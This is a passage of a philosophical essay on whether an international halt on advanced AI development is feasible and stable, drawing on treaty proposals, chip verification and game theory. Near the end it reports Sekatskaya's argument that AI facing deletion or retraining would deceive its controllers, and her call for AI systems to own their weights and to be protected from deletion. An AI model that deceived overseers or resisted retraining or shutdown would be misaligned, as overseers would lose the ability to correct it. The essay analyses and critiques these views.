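Wiens cites the "theory of the second best", by the economists Lipsey and Lancaster, against the natural reply that reformers should get as close to the ideal as they can. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when one condition for an ideal outcome cannot be met, the best available outcome does not necessarily meet the others. Gilabert discusses a simpler illustration from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. Gilabert answers that we can use the principles that come with an ideal to judge which resemblances matter. A drinker who knows that she cares about taste rather than colour will not be misled by the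 mixture's resemblance to red wine.

Wiens thinks philosophers should start from actual failures rather than ideals. They should find out what causes the failures, compare the remedies, and choose one that leaves room for later improvement. He admits that reformers who work this way could get stuck with a modest improvement when a greater one was possible, but he thinks people who pursue ideals have no better foresight.

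A halt seems to survive this criticism fairly well, since it is a proposed remedy for a particular danger and its advocates want it within years rather than centuries. However, the point about second best does apply. A halt that one major power ignored would closely resemble a complete halt, but it might achieve much less, or even do harm if that power were the least careful.

### A frontier without a sharp edge

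Wiens's frontier is a line, even if nobody can say exactly where it runs, but the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that such a line exists. In *How Do We Define the Feasible Set?*, Cowen (2004) points out that people could feasibly give one per cent more of their income to charity, and that expecting everyone to give 90 per cent is utopian, but no particular dollar in between marks the start of infeasibility. He makes the same point about Charles Fourier, a utopian socialist who thought that socialism would bring oceans of lemonade. If an ocean is too much to hope for, it is still unclear whether a lake, a pond or a swimming pool would be.

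Textbooks draw a budget constraint as a line that separates what people can afford from what they cannot. Cowen replaces it with a band that gets darker as proposals become more ambitious and less feasible. Perhaps common sense can rule out the oceans of lemonade, but most political disputes are about proposals within the band.

Every reformer therefore faces what Cowen, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit, calls a "war on two fronts". Cowen's example is Milton Friedman's proposal to abolish price supports for milk. Friedman has to persuade the dairy lobby that his free market is not too utopian, although it is more utopian than the status quo. He also has to reject proposals that are better and more utopian than his own, probably by calling them unrealistic. People tend to fight on one front at a time, so they may not notice that an argument they use on one front would defeat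 them on the other.

Amodei, for example, supports a slower pace but not a pause. A sceptic could object that competition will prevent companies from slowing down, which is also a common reason for thinking a pause infeasible. Amodei may well be right that a slower pace is feasible and a pause is not, but he needs to explain the difference. Some advocates of a halt also have to defend their position against a more ambitious proposal, since they reject a permanent worldwide ban as unrealistic or unnecessary.

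Two simple policies would avoid the war. One is to favour whatever is best and ignore feasibility, as Fourier did. The other is to treat anything better than the status quo as a fantasy, on the grounds that people would already have adopted it if they could. Cowen calls this second view Panglossian and notes that almost everybody rejects it. He prefers to take both considerations into account:

best feasible option = f(desirability, feasibility)

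The value of f rises with both desirability and feasibility, so we can drop any option that is worse and less feasible than another. For example, totalitarian communism in the United States would be both worse and less feasible than the status quo. Among the remaining options, the better ones are always less feasible.

Two people can agree about how desirable each remaining option is and still choose differently. Cowen imagines a classical liberal who accepts that a large welfare state with wise and benevolent rulers would be better than a small state with ordinary ones. She may still favour the small state, either because she is less optimistic than her opponent about finding wise rulers or because she gives feasibility more weight. People who disagree about a halt may likewise disagree about how likely it is, or agree on that but disagree about how much the likelihood matters. Evidence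 about treaties would help only with the first kind of disagreement.

Cowen does not say how much weight each consideration should have, because he thinks this would take a much fuller treatment of ethics. One candidate for f is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. But his notion of feasibility is broader than probability, since he allows that a proposal may also count as more feasible if it is more like the world we know. That would make his formula hard to apply to AI. A halt would break sharply with current policy, while continued development would keep the policy but might transform the world. Which is "more like the world we know" depends on whether we compare the policies or their results.

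### Duties to make more things feasible

If reformers can move the frontier, they may sometimes have a duty to do so. Gilabert calls this a **dynamic duty**, a duty to change circumstances so that something worthwhile becomes achievable or more likely to succeed, rather than to achieve it in present circumstances. For example, workers campaigned for and won the vote, then used it to win limits on working hours.

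Gilabert's main example shows that the best immediate option can be the wrong choice. Celeste, who leads a progressive party, could join a coalition that would win the next election and pass some modest reforms. But a less progressive party would dominate that coalition, and deeper reform would become very unlikely for the foreseeable future. She could instead stay out, build up her own party, and lead a coalition after the following election. Joining is better if she considers only what is feasible now, but she may do better to stay out if she also considers what each choice would make feasible later.

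Wiens thinks dynamic duties make no sense on his account. If a series of steps leads to the outcome, the outcome is already accessible, and nobody needs to *make* it feasible. Gilabert answers that the difference is only in terminology. We can say that the English speaker who wants to interpret at a Portuguese hospital is already able to, because she could take lessons first, or that the lessons would give her an ability she now lacks. She has the same reason to take the lessons either way. Gilabert seems right about this, but the choice of words can matter in politics. A minister who says that a halt "is not feasible" may mean that nobody could enforce one this year, but an audience could easily conclude that nothing can be done.

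A dynamic duty is not absolute. Gilabert notes that the intermediate stage on the way to a better outcome may violate people's rights, become permanent, or carry a serious risk of catastrophe. When the stakes are extremely high and nobody can estimate the probabilities, he suggests it may be appropriate to choose the path with the least bad worst case. He also counts ignorance as a soft constraint, so there can be a duty to find out more about what is achievable.

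### A frontier that may be shrinking

Frontiers can move inwards too. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide they want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written a technical plan for a halt. But the argument is also meant for governments that see no need for a halt today and might want one later.

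Barnett has in mind restraint based on the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. States would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. This approach depends on training a model taking far more chips than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model, so it is much easier to prevent people from training a dangerous model than from using one.

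Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this option. Three of the developments matter most.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. But chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile them. If enough chips end up in unknown places, no state can be confident that its rivals are obeying the ban.

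**Better algorithms.** The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability is falling each year by an estimated factor of 3 to 60. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,200 after four years at the slower rate, or about 28 after two years at the faster one. Inspectors might find a cluster of 1,200 chips but would have little hope of finding one of 28.

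Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help build another model that would, or be modified to do either. Once a developer has trained such a model, deleting it does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copies remain. The largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte. If the developer or a thief publishes the model, stopping its use may be practically impossible.

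Barnett also judges how easily governments could reverse each development:

| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computing power; the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models; the release of models that can survive and spread on their own |
| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips; more widespread chip production; training across many small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the US and China |
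| Reversible | Ways to cheat chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern matters for the necessity claim. People who call a halt infeasible usually cite political obstacles, several of which are in the bottom row. Barnett notes, for example, that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. The developments in the top row are technical. If a government waits for the politics to improve, a halt might become unenforceable in the meantime.

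Barnett recommends five measures, none of which is a halt:

- Find out where existing chips are, build location tracking into new ones, and encourage small users to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip production concentrated, using export controls on the equipment that makes chips.
- Develop monitoring that can distinguish training from other uses and withstand tampering by a state.
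- Require AI companies to report their models' capabilities, and protect employees who raise concerns.
- Begin talks between the US and China, perhaps by exchanging information about the locations of large data centres.

The case for doing this now is that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return, so Barnett advises them to act early instead of waiting for clearer signs.

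The argument is good if the measures cost little and the point of no return is still ahead. Barnett says that the costs would be relatively small but does not estimate them. And if nobody can tell where that point is, we may have already passed it. The plan assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, so if a company has secretly trained one that is, governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. Still, uncertainty about whether it is too late is a poor reason to do nothing, unless the measures cost a great deal.

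### When time is short

Gilabert's examples take years or decades. If restraining AI could become impossible within a few years, some ways of making it more feasible will take effect too late.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance each year that a halt becomes permanently unenforceable. A slow programme of diplomacy and institution-building would take four years, after which governments that tried for a halt would have a 0.5 chance of success. A quick programme to track chips would take one year and give them a chance of only 0.3. Allowing for the chance that the option disappears first, the figures are:

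slow: 0.8⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.20

quick: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

So the quick programme is better, although it would achieve less if time were unlimited. If the yearly chance of losing the option were only 5%, the slow programme would win by about 0.41 to 0.29. Shortage of time changes what the duty requires here, but doesn't cancel it. It also gives governments a reason to start with measures that keep the option open longer, such as controls on chip-making equipment, because these leave more time for everything else.

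The duty is more vulnerable to the objection that preparing for a halt uses money and political goodwill that governments could otherwise put into research on making AI safe, which might do more good if the halt never comes. Some of the measures could also work against each other. Barnett wants small users to rent from large data-centre companies, but also lists the political influence of AI companies as a threat to restraint. Some data-centre companies are also AI companies, so a rental policy that keeps chips easy to track could also strengthen the firms most likely to lobby against a halt.

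Some people would also deny that the option is worth having. Gilabert says we can have a duty to make ourselves *less* powerful, and suggests nuclear disarmament as a possible example. A critic might say the same about the power to monitor every large data centre in the world, which governments could use for purposes other than safety. This objection is stronger against permanent tracking of every chip than against US-China talks or whistleblower protection, so it gives governments a reason to choose among Barnett's measures rather than reject them all.

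A government that does nothing to keep a halt possible may eventually be able to say truthfully that a halt is infeasible. That would be a weak excuse if it had ignored cheap measures, and a better one if the measures had been expensive or if it had spent the money on something more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

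## Reaching a halt and keeping it

A government that keeps a halt possible, and then gets its rivals to agree to one, still has to make the halt last. Development can safely resume only when researchers have solved certain problems, and nobody knows when that will be, so a halt might have to outlast the leaders who signed it. Philosophers call an outcome **accessible** if people can reach it from where they are, and **stable** if it would last once reached.

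### Socialism on a camping trip

Cohen (2009), in *Why Not Socialism?*, draws the distinction while asking whether socialism is feasible. He begins with friends on a camping trip who share their equipment and the chores. Most people, Cohen thinks, would prefer this to a trip on which everyone charged each other for using their gear. But a whole society might not be able to live that way permanently.

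Cohen asks whether socialism would work, and be stable, if we were in a position to introduce it. He sets aside whether we could get there from here. Political and ideological forces, including the belief that socialism is infeasible, might be strong enough to prevent it. One worry about whether socialism would work is that people are too selfish. Another is that even generous people would not know how to run an economy on generosity, whereas everyone knows how to run one on greed and fear. Cohen thinks the second problem is the main one and is agnostic about whether anyone will ever solve it.

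Stability also depends on how a new arrangement changes the attitudes of the people living under it. Cohen asks whether a working socialist society would strengthen or weaken the attitudes it needs. A halt could likewise strengthen or weaken its own support. Because a successful halt would leave no catastrophe to point to, voters might come to think the danger had been exaggerated. But companies that had given up frontier research would have less reason to lobby for its return, and governments might trust each other more after years of inspections.

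Brennan and Pettit (2005), in *The Feasibility Issue* (also the title of Southwood's survey), complain that political philosophers often neglect this side of feasibility. Philosophers tend to compare institutions on the assumption that people will generally comply with whichever one is in place, but whether people will comply is what a reformer most needs to find out. Economists are more careful, since they ask whether an institution gives people an incentive to comply. Brennan and Pettit want "arrangements that ordinary humans are able to sustain" (quoted in Lawford-Smith).

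Almost any treaty banning dangerous AI would work if everyone obeyed it, but it is hard to write one that governments would still want to obey ten years later, when some have new leaders and cheating has become easier.

### The spinning top

Wiens holds that an outcome can be feasible without being stable. He says it is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, although a nudge will knock it over. He would treat stability as usually making an outcome more desirable. On this view, a halt that lasted only a week would be feasible but would have almost no value.

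Lawford-Smith had considered this division before Wiens's paper appeared. She grants that we could count stability under desirability, because pursuing something that won't last is usually a waste of effort unless it is a step towards something else. But she thinks political proposals come with a time span, even if nobody mentions it, so the question is whether an outcome *of that length* is feasible. It is feasible to balance a top for a few seconds but not for a week, so the top is no longer a counterexample once we specify the duration.

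Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, finds both uses in ordinary speech. People who say that communism is infeasible because human nature would make it collapse count stability as part of feasibility, while people who say that it is feasible to balance a top do not. Guillery also points out that an outcome could be inaccessible but stable. For example, human nature might prevent us from ever reaching anarchism but be compatible with it if we were already there. A halt might be like this if two governments could accept inspections indefinitely but neither could accept being the first to admit an inspector.

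Lawford-Smith's approach seems more useful for a halt because it requires people to specify how long the halt would last, and a six-month halt is a very different proposal from a twenty-year one. Wiens's approach is also harmless, as long as nobody counts the same weakness twice. Someone who has already lowered a halt's value because it might collapse should not then multiply that value by the probability of a halt that lasts.

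### How long is long enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that governments have a 0.2 chance of reaching a halt if they try, and that a halt, once reached, has a 0.4 chance of lasting until development can proceed safely. Then

P(lasting halt) = P(reached) × P(lasts | reached) = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

The second factor depends on how long the halt is needed. Suppose safety research would take ten years and a halt has the same chance of collapsing each year. If the halt has a 0.4 chance of surviving all ten years, it has about a 9% chance of collapsing in any one of them. If the research took only three years, the halt would have a 0.76 chance of lasting long enough, and the product would be 0.15. If it took twenty years, the figures would be 0.16 and 0.03. So people who agree about politics may still disagree about how feasible a lasting halt is, because they disagree about how hard it is to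 make AI safe.

The two factors also affect each other. A vague treaty without inspections would be easier to sign but also easier to break. Suppose that insisting on inspections lowered the chance of an agreement from 0.2 to 0.15 but raised its chance of lasting from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance of getting a lasting agreement would then rise from 0.08 to 0.09, so the negotiators should insist on inspections.

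As a measure of what a halt is worth, however, 0.08 is too low if a halt that ends early has some value. With a 9% yearly chance of collapse, a halt would on average complete about six of the ten years. Researchers could use that time to make AI safer, and governments could use it to build an inspectorate or negotiate a better treaty. Suppose that a halt of full length is worth 100 and one that ends early is worth 30, compared with no halt. The expected value is then

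0.08 × 100 + 0.12 × 30 = 11.6

rather than 8. The 0.12 is the chance that governments reach a halt and then lose it. This assumes that researchers use the time well and that a collapse does not leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. If a collapse did so much damage that the 30 became a negative number, the product would overstate the value of trying.

### A treaty meant to last for decades

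The most detailed proposal for a halt, by Scher and colleagues, aims to postpone artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think the delay may last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but it would stay small so it could change the agreement's terms quickly.

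The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without either |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale.

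Several parts of the proposal are meant to make the halt last. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise make the training limits too loose within a few years. Inspectors would look for violations by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The council could also change the training limits.

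Another measure is the control of chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect quite small firms and university departments. Intelligence agencies would use sales records, power consumption and informants to look for undeclared chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to declared ones.

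The coalition would also need to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt observed only by the US and China would fail when the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years. They propose attracting other states with security and access to AI infrastructure, pressuring reluctant ones with sanctions, and disrupting a project to build superintelligence if necessary. They expect the US and China to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. That may be right, but the halt would then depend heavily on both countries staying committed.

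These features make the halt more stable but harder to reach. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that both sides would risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that a broad power to search for chips could help an authoritarian government. In 2025 they thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. Because governments lack the political will, they propose building up to the treaty in stages and having a text ready in case governments change their minds.

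### Checking that rivals comply

A halt between states that distrust each other can last only if each can detect cheating by the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the US and China might detect cheating by a well-resourced government.

Verifying a halt begins with finding the chips. Inspectors could start straight away by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A less intrusive method would use chips that report their own location. A verifier could check these reports by timing the chips' responses to servers around the world. But each chip would sign its reports with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

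Finding out what a known chip is doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of its work and let a verifier repeat some of it, but this requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. A secure processor attached to each chip could also monitor its work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

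Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even very soon, but only with substantial political will. They explicitly assume that will, which they define as committed support from key decision-makers. Most of the mechanisms they describe still need years of research, so governments would often have to make up for missing technology by letting foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. The US government showed comparable resolve after the September 11 attacks, but governments seldom do so without a shock.

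Assuming political will is reasonable in a study of what governments could do if they tried. It separates technical obstacles from political ones, and the result counts against the claim that a halt is infeasible because nobody could verify it. But the result is no evidence that governments will acquire the will, so a favourable verdict on verification is not a forecast. The will would also have to last, because a regime that relies on inspectors having free access weakens when a less committed government turns them away. Tamper-resistant monitoring devices would depend less on continuing goodwill, so research on them might help more with maintaining a halt than with reaching one.

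### The argument that no country should pause

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes beyond doubts about political will and argues that pausing is a **dominated strategy** for any country that wants to survive, however dangerous superintelligence may be. This means that some other strategy does at least as well whatever the rival does, and better in at least one case.

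The argument starts from how rivals manage to cooperate at all. In game theory, players who meet again and again can sustain cooperation if the value of future cooperation is greater than the gain from cheating now. This result, known as the folk theorem, assumes that the game is likely enough to continue. The essay argues that a race to superintelligence would end for good once somebody crossed a certain threshold of capability, because everyone else would have to capitulate. If pₜ is the chance that somebody crosses it in year t, the chance that nobody ever does is

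(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The chance that the game never ends stays above zero only if the yearly chance of it ending shrinks fast enough. If the yearly chance stayed at 5%, the probability that the game was still going would be 0.36 after twenty years and 0.08 after fifty. And because the game would end when one player chose to win it, people who expected it to end would be tempted to cheat.

The essay also claims that nobody could verify compliance. A country that used a nuclear weapon would reveal itself within minutes, but a secret AI project could look exactly like safety research or narrow AI development until it crossed the threshold.

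The third step uses a rule called minimax regret to choose when the probabilities are unknown. The regret of a choice is the difference between what you get and the most you could have got by choosing differently, and the rule is to pick the choice whose greatest possible regret is smallest. A country that pauses might end up permanently subordinate to a rival that cheated and won. If it cheats instead, it might get caught and suffer sanctions or military strikes. The essay treats the first loss as far greater, so under this rule the country should cheat. It concedes that this ranking is open to dispute if the punishment is nuclear war.

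The essay concludes from this that uncertainty is a reason against caution. A country could safely pause only if it were confident that its rival was very unlikely to cheat, and it can never be that confident. Once a country has started cheating, each advance also makes the next one easier.

The first step seems weak, because a halt has to last only until development can proceed safely. The third has a more serious problem. Pausing is clearly better than racing if the rival would keep to the halt and racing would kill everyone, and that one case is enough to show that pausing is not dominated. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* similarly objects that the AI systems may be the only winners, in which case the country that cheats loses too. The author replies that the prize then becomes a lottery, but that this makes verification no easier. A limit on computing power might also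 fail if someone found a way to cross the threshold with less of it, and the countries most likely to cheat may be the most reckless.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build the chance of catastrophe into a model of two rival countries. Each country either races or joins a moratorium on superintelligence, which means that it pauses to make development as safe as possible. One of them eventually wins. The payoffs are:

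- 1 for a country that wins safely
- 1 − W for a country whose rival wins safely, where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures the winner's advantage
- −C for both countries if the winner loses control of its AI

A country that pauses and wins does so safely, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also makes a country more likely to win against a rival that pauses. If s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, so that s = 0.85, a country does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

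C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × L − 1

Here L is the country's chance of losing when both countries choose the same strategy, and σ measures technological uncertainty. When σ is high, racing adds less to a country's chance of winning. So the condition is easier to meet if the winner gains less, if luck matters more, or if the country is ahead.

Suppose that the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, so that L = 0.5, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Then C has to be at least 1.59. In other words, catastrophe has to be about 1.6 times as far below a complete but safe defeat as victory is above it. With three values of C, the model gives a country these expected payoffs:

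| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer that both paused. This is the essay's conclusion, and Roussel and colleagues call it Preemption. When C is 3, each country wants to do whatever the other does. Both would rather pause, but neither wants to pause alone, so they need to trust each other. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, because a second racer further raises the chance of catastrophe. Pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does when C is about 8.9.

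Unequal countries may face a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses and the weaker country races to overtake it. If the leader would win nine times in ten when both countries made the same choice, this happens for values of C between about 1 and 3.7. A large lead therefore makes a halt more attractive to the leader but can make it harder for the follower to accept.

C depends on how bad each country's leaders believe a catastrophe would be, compared with how much they value beating their rival. Their figure may be lower than that of the many people who would put C far above 10 if catastrophe meant human extinction. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, but they think governments are becoming more worried about losing control.

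### Where the two analyses part

The essay claims that every call for a pause relies on the folk theorem. The model is a counterexample. Its two countries play only once, so the prospect of future cooperation can't keep them honest, but they still have good reason to pause if cheating is likely enough to end in a disaster they would share. Even minimax regret favours pausing in the example above once C is greater than about 2.9, if we measure regret by the payoffs in the table. The essay reaches the opposite answer because it counts punishment as the worst result of cheating, when the worst result could be a catastrophe.

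The two analyses also differ on how much trust a halt needs. In the same example, a country that puts C at 2 should pause if it thinks there is at least a 79% chance that its rival will pause too. The threshold falls to 48% if C is 3 and to 20% if C is 5. None of these figures is close to the near-certainty that the essay demands. Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model, but inspections could matter a good deal to a country that needs a 79% chance and currently sees a 50% one. An objection in the spirit of the essay is that nobody can know these probabilities. That is a fair worry about the exact figures, but governments have to act on some estimate of how likely their rivals are to cheat, and evidence from inspectors can improve it.

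The model has its own weaknesses. It represents each country as a single rational agent, but a president may care more about the next election than about a catastrophe after it. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also assume that a country that pauses can make its AI completely safe, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Most importantly, a moratorium is "stable" in their sense if neither country would gain by leaving it unilaterally, given its current payoffs. Cohen asked whether an arrangement would last, and payoffs can change. Roussel and colleagues suggest that in a longer game a country would pause until it had more to gain from beating its rival than from making AI any safer. Suppose that research during the halt cut the risk of catastrophe in a race from 15% to 5%. By their formula, a country in the evenly matched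 example would then stay in only if C were at least 2.9, rather than 1.6. Two countries that put C at 2 would keep the halt at first and abandon it later, because the research had made racing less dangerous. They would then race at a 5% risk instead of 15%, so a halt that failed in this way would still have made them safer.

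## When a small chance is too small to count

Suppose governments have an 8% chance of securing a halt that lasts long enough. Some people would say this is too low for a halt to count as an alternative. On their view, anyone deciding what to do about AI should set the halt aside and choose the best option with a reasonable chance of success. If all such options involve building risky AI, the third premise of the necessity claim is true, even though a halt is possible.

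This view needs a threshold, a chance of success below which an option no longer counts. Brennan and Southwood's definition requires a "reasonable" probability of success, and Stemplowska suggested a threshold of 50%. Such a threshold makes feasibility yes-or-no again, but it excludes far more than Lawford-Smith's binary test, which counts anything with a chance above zero as feasible.

### Reasons for having a threshold

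Governments have limited attention and can make only so much political effort. A minister's staff may have time to prepare only three proposals for a summit on AI, and they can't estimate the odds and benefits of every unlikely option first. A government that uses up its goodwill with a rival on a treaty that will almost certainly fail may have none left for a smaller agreement, such as a promise to report accidents.

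Wishful plans can also do harm. Southwood mentions the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as a reminder of what can happen when planners ignore how institutions work and what motivates people. A government that relied on talks to bring about a halt might cut its spending on research into controlling advanced AI, and have nothing ready if the talks collapsed.

Advice also has to be usable. Southwood quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who complains that theories demanding the infeasible often seem like "moral fantasies", or "manuals for how God ought to have ordained the order of things". A safety team at an AI company deciding what to do next year gets little help from being told that the great powers ought to trust each other.

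These are good reasons, but they support different rules. Limited attention justifies a rough filter, which the staff can relax if they get more time or someone else has already done the analysis. The danger of wishful planning is a reason not to rely on a halt, but people can still work for one. Whether advice is usable depends on who receives it, since a president can affect trust between the great powers.

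### What is worth deliberating about

A more principled case for a threshold starts from the purpose of deliberation. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood examines how people use judgements of feasibility, because competent speakers disagree too much about the word itself. He argues that we use these judgements to determine which actions are fit to deliberate about, and that an action's being feasible is simply its being fit in this way. By deliberation he means reflectively weighing considerations to decide what to do.

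One of Southwood's examples is a person recovering from a surfing accident who wonders whether to take up surfing again. She can count her enjoyment in favour and the danger against. It would be odd to count the feasibility of surfing in favour too, because that only means she has a decision to make. He concludes that if we cannot feasibly eliminate poverty, deciding *not* to eliminate it is as much a mistake as deciding to. He compares this to the limits of a country's legal authority. Australia cannot make a valid law about helmets for skateboarders in New Zealand, however sensible helmets may be.

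On this account, the point of deliberating is to determine what we will do by deciding to do it. An action is therefore unfit for deliberation if we could not perform it, if we could not bring ourselves to decide on it, or if our decision would not determine whether we succeed. Hitting the bullseye 100 times in a row blindfolded is unfit for the last reason. Someone might do it by a miracle, but she would have failed in nearly every other case where she made the same decision. How unlikely we are to decide on an action doesn't matter, so the chicken dance is still fit for deliberation.

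Southwood gives no figure for the threshold, which is whatever chance of success, given that we try, an action needs to be fit for deliberation. An 8% chance of a halt is much higher than the chance of hitting 100 bullseyes blindfolded, but it still leaves the result mostly outside any one government's control.

He also considers actions that several parties would have to take together. If their disagreement is intractable, they have no prospect of deciding jointly, so the action is not worth deliberating about. His example is an agreement between the United States and China on the use of the South China Sea. A halt might belong in the same category. However, governments often cannot tell whether a disagreement is intractable until they have negotiated, so intractability would be a strange reason not to start negotiating.

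### Two arguments that set a halt aside

Some arguments about AI follow this pattern without naming a threshold. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable, and that a company that held back would only leave the work to competitors, who would finish it almost as soon. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he added, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would convince those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

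From the remaining options, he proposed a "slight moderation" of the pace, in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This would hold the autocracies back for a few years, and the democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. Industry standards and regulation would restrain the race among the democracies' own companies. He wanted only limited rules for the time being, though he saw a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted.

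This alternative was not easy to achieve either. Amodei admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures because there was so much money to be made from AI, but he kept advocating them. He could reply that the United States can restrict its own exports without its rivals' consent, which a halt would need. That probably does make export controls more feasible, but it doesn't show that a halt is so much less feasible that we should ignore it.

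In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) concedes more to advocates of a halt. She thinks attempts to control superintelligent AI will fail, because a system that faces deletion or retraining has reason to deceive its controllers. She accepts that a permanent, universal freeze on developing superintelligence would be the safest choice, but she thinks nobody could reliably enforce one and sees "virtually no chance" that it will come about voluntarily. As evidence, she cites the open letter of March 2023, which asked AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months but did not lead to a pause.

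Having ruled out a freeze and concluded that control is bound to fail, Sekatskaya proposes a social contract between humans and AI systems. AI systems would become legal persons that own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need, and deleting one would be a crime. She calls this "the only realistic solution" and expects it to come gradually, as each side earns the other's trust.

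She does not estimate the chance that governments would agree to this, and she expects the owners of AI systems to resist it. Her plan would have legislatures take away the AI industry's most valuable property, so it surely faces some of the same obstacles as a freeze, including the fear of falling behind a rival that keeps its AI systems as tools. If "virtually no chance" is enough to rule out a freeze, her own plan has to pass the same test. If she defends it as the only option left, she is arguing that an unlikely plan is worth pursuing when everything else leads to disaster, and an advocate of a freeze could argue the same.

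### How judgements of infeasibility go wrong

One of the three errors about feasibility that Southwood lists is treating what is unlikely to happen as infeasible. Sekatskaya's "virtually no chance" could be criticized for this, because it is about whether anyone will adopt a freeze voluntarily. The failure of the 2023 letter shows that companies did not try to pause, but it does not show that a pause would have failed if they had tried. Her point about enforcement is a better reason to think a freeze infeasible, because it concerns what would happen if states did try.

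Another error is to judge the wrong proposal. Sekatskaya rejects a permanent freeze, but the proposed halt would last only until development can proceed safely. Amodei's remarks about single companies, and about democracies acting alone, are objections to partial pauses. His only reason that applies directly to a halt by treaty is that authoritarian countries would be hard to persuade, and the model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that self-interest might sometimes persuade them.

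People also call things infeasible because they think them wrong. Someone who believes that governments should never have the power to monitor every data centre may go from saying "we must not" to saying "we can't". Some philosophers come close to making this move part of the definition of feasibility. On the cost-based accounts that Southwood attributes to Räikkä, Buchanan and Miller, something is feasible if we can achieve it without undue costs. In Miller's version, an action is too costly if it would require people to go against their fundamental values and convictions. A halt might then be infeasible for a country that could easily admit foreign inspectors but regards them as an intolerable affront to its sovereignty.

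Southwood objects that cost and feasibility are separate questions. He also points out that these accounts risk being circular. If "achievable without undue costs" just means "feasible without undue costs", they define feasibility in terms of itself, so they need some other account of what is achievable. In his work with Matthew Lindauer, he reports, people were reluctant to call a very costly proposal feasible, but the reluctance could disappear once someone stated the costs explicitly. This suggests that they were using "infeasible" to hint at the costs.

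Defenders of cost-based accounts might say that some costs are too terrible even to consider, and Southwood agrees. He should not deliberate, for example, about whether to abandon his toddler in a supermarket during a tantrum. But abandoning the child is perfectly feasible, which is partly why it matters that he rules it out on moral grounds. Similarly, opponents of a halt who think the necessary surveillance would be monstrous have an argument worth hearing, but they hide it if they call the halt infeasible.

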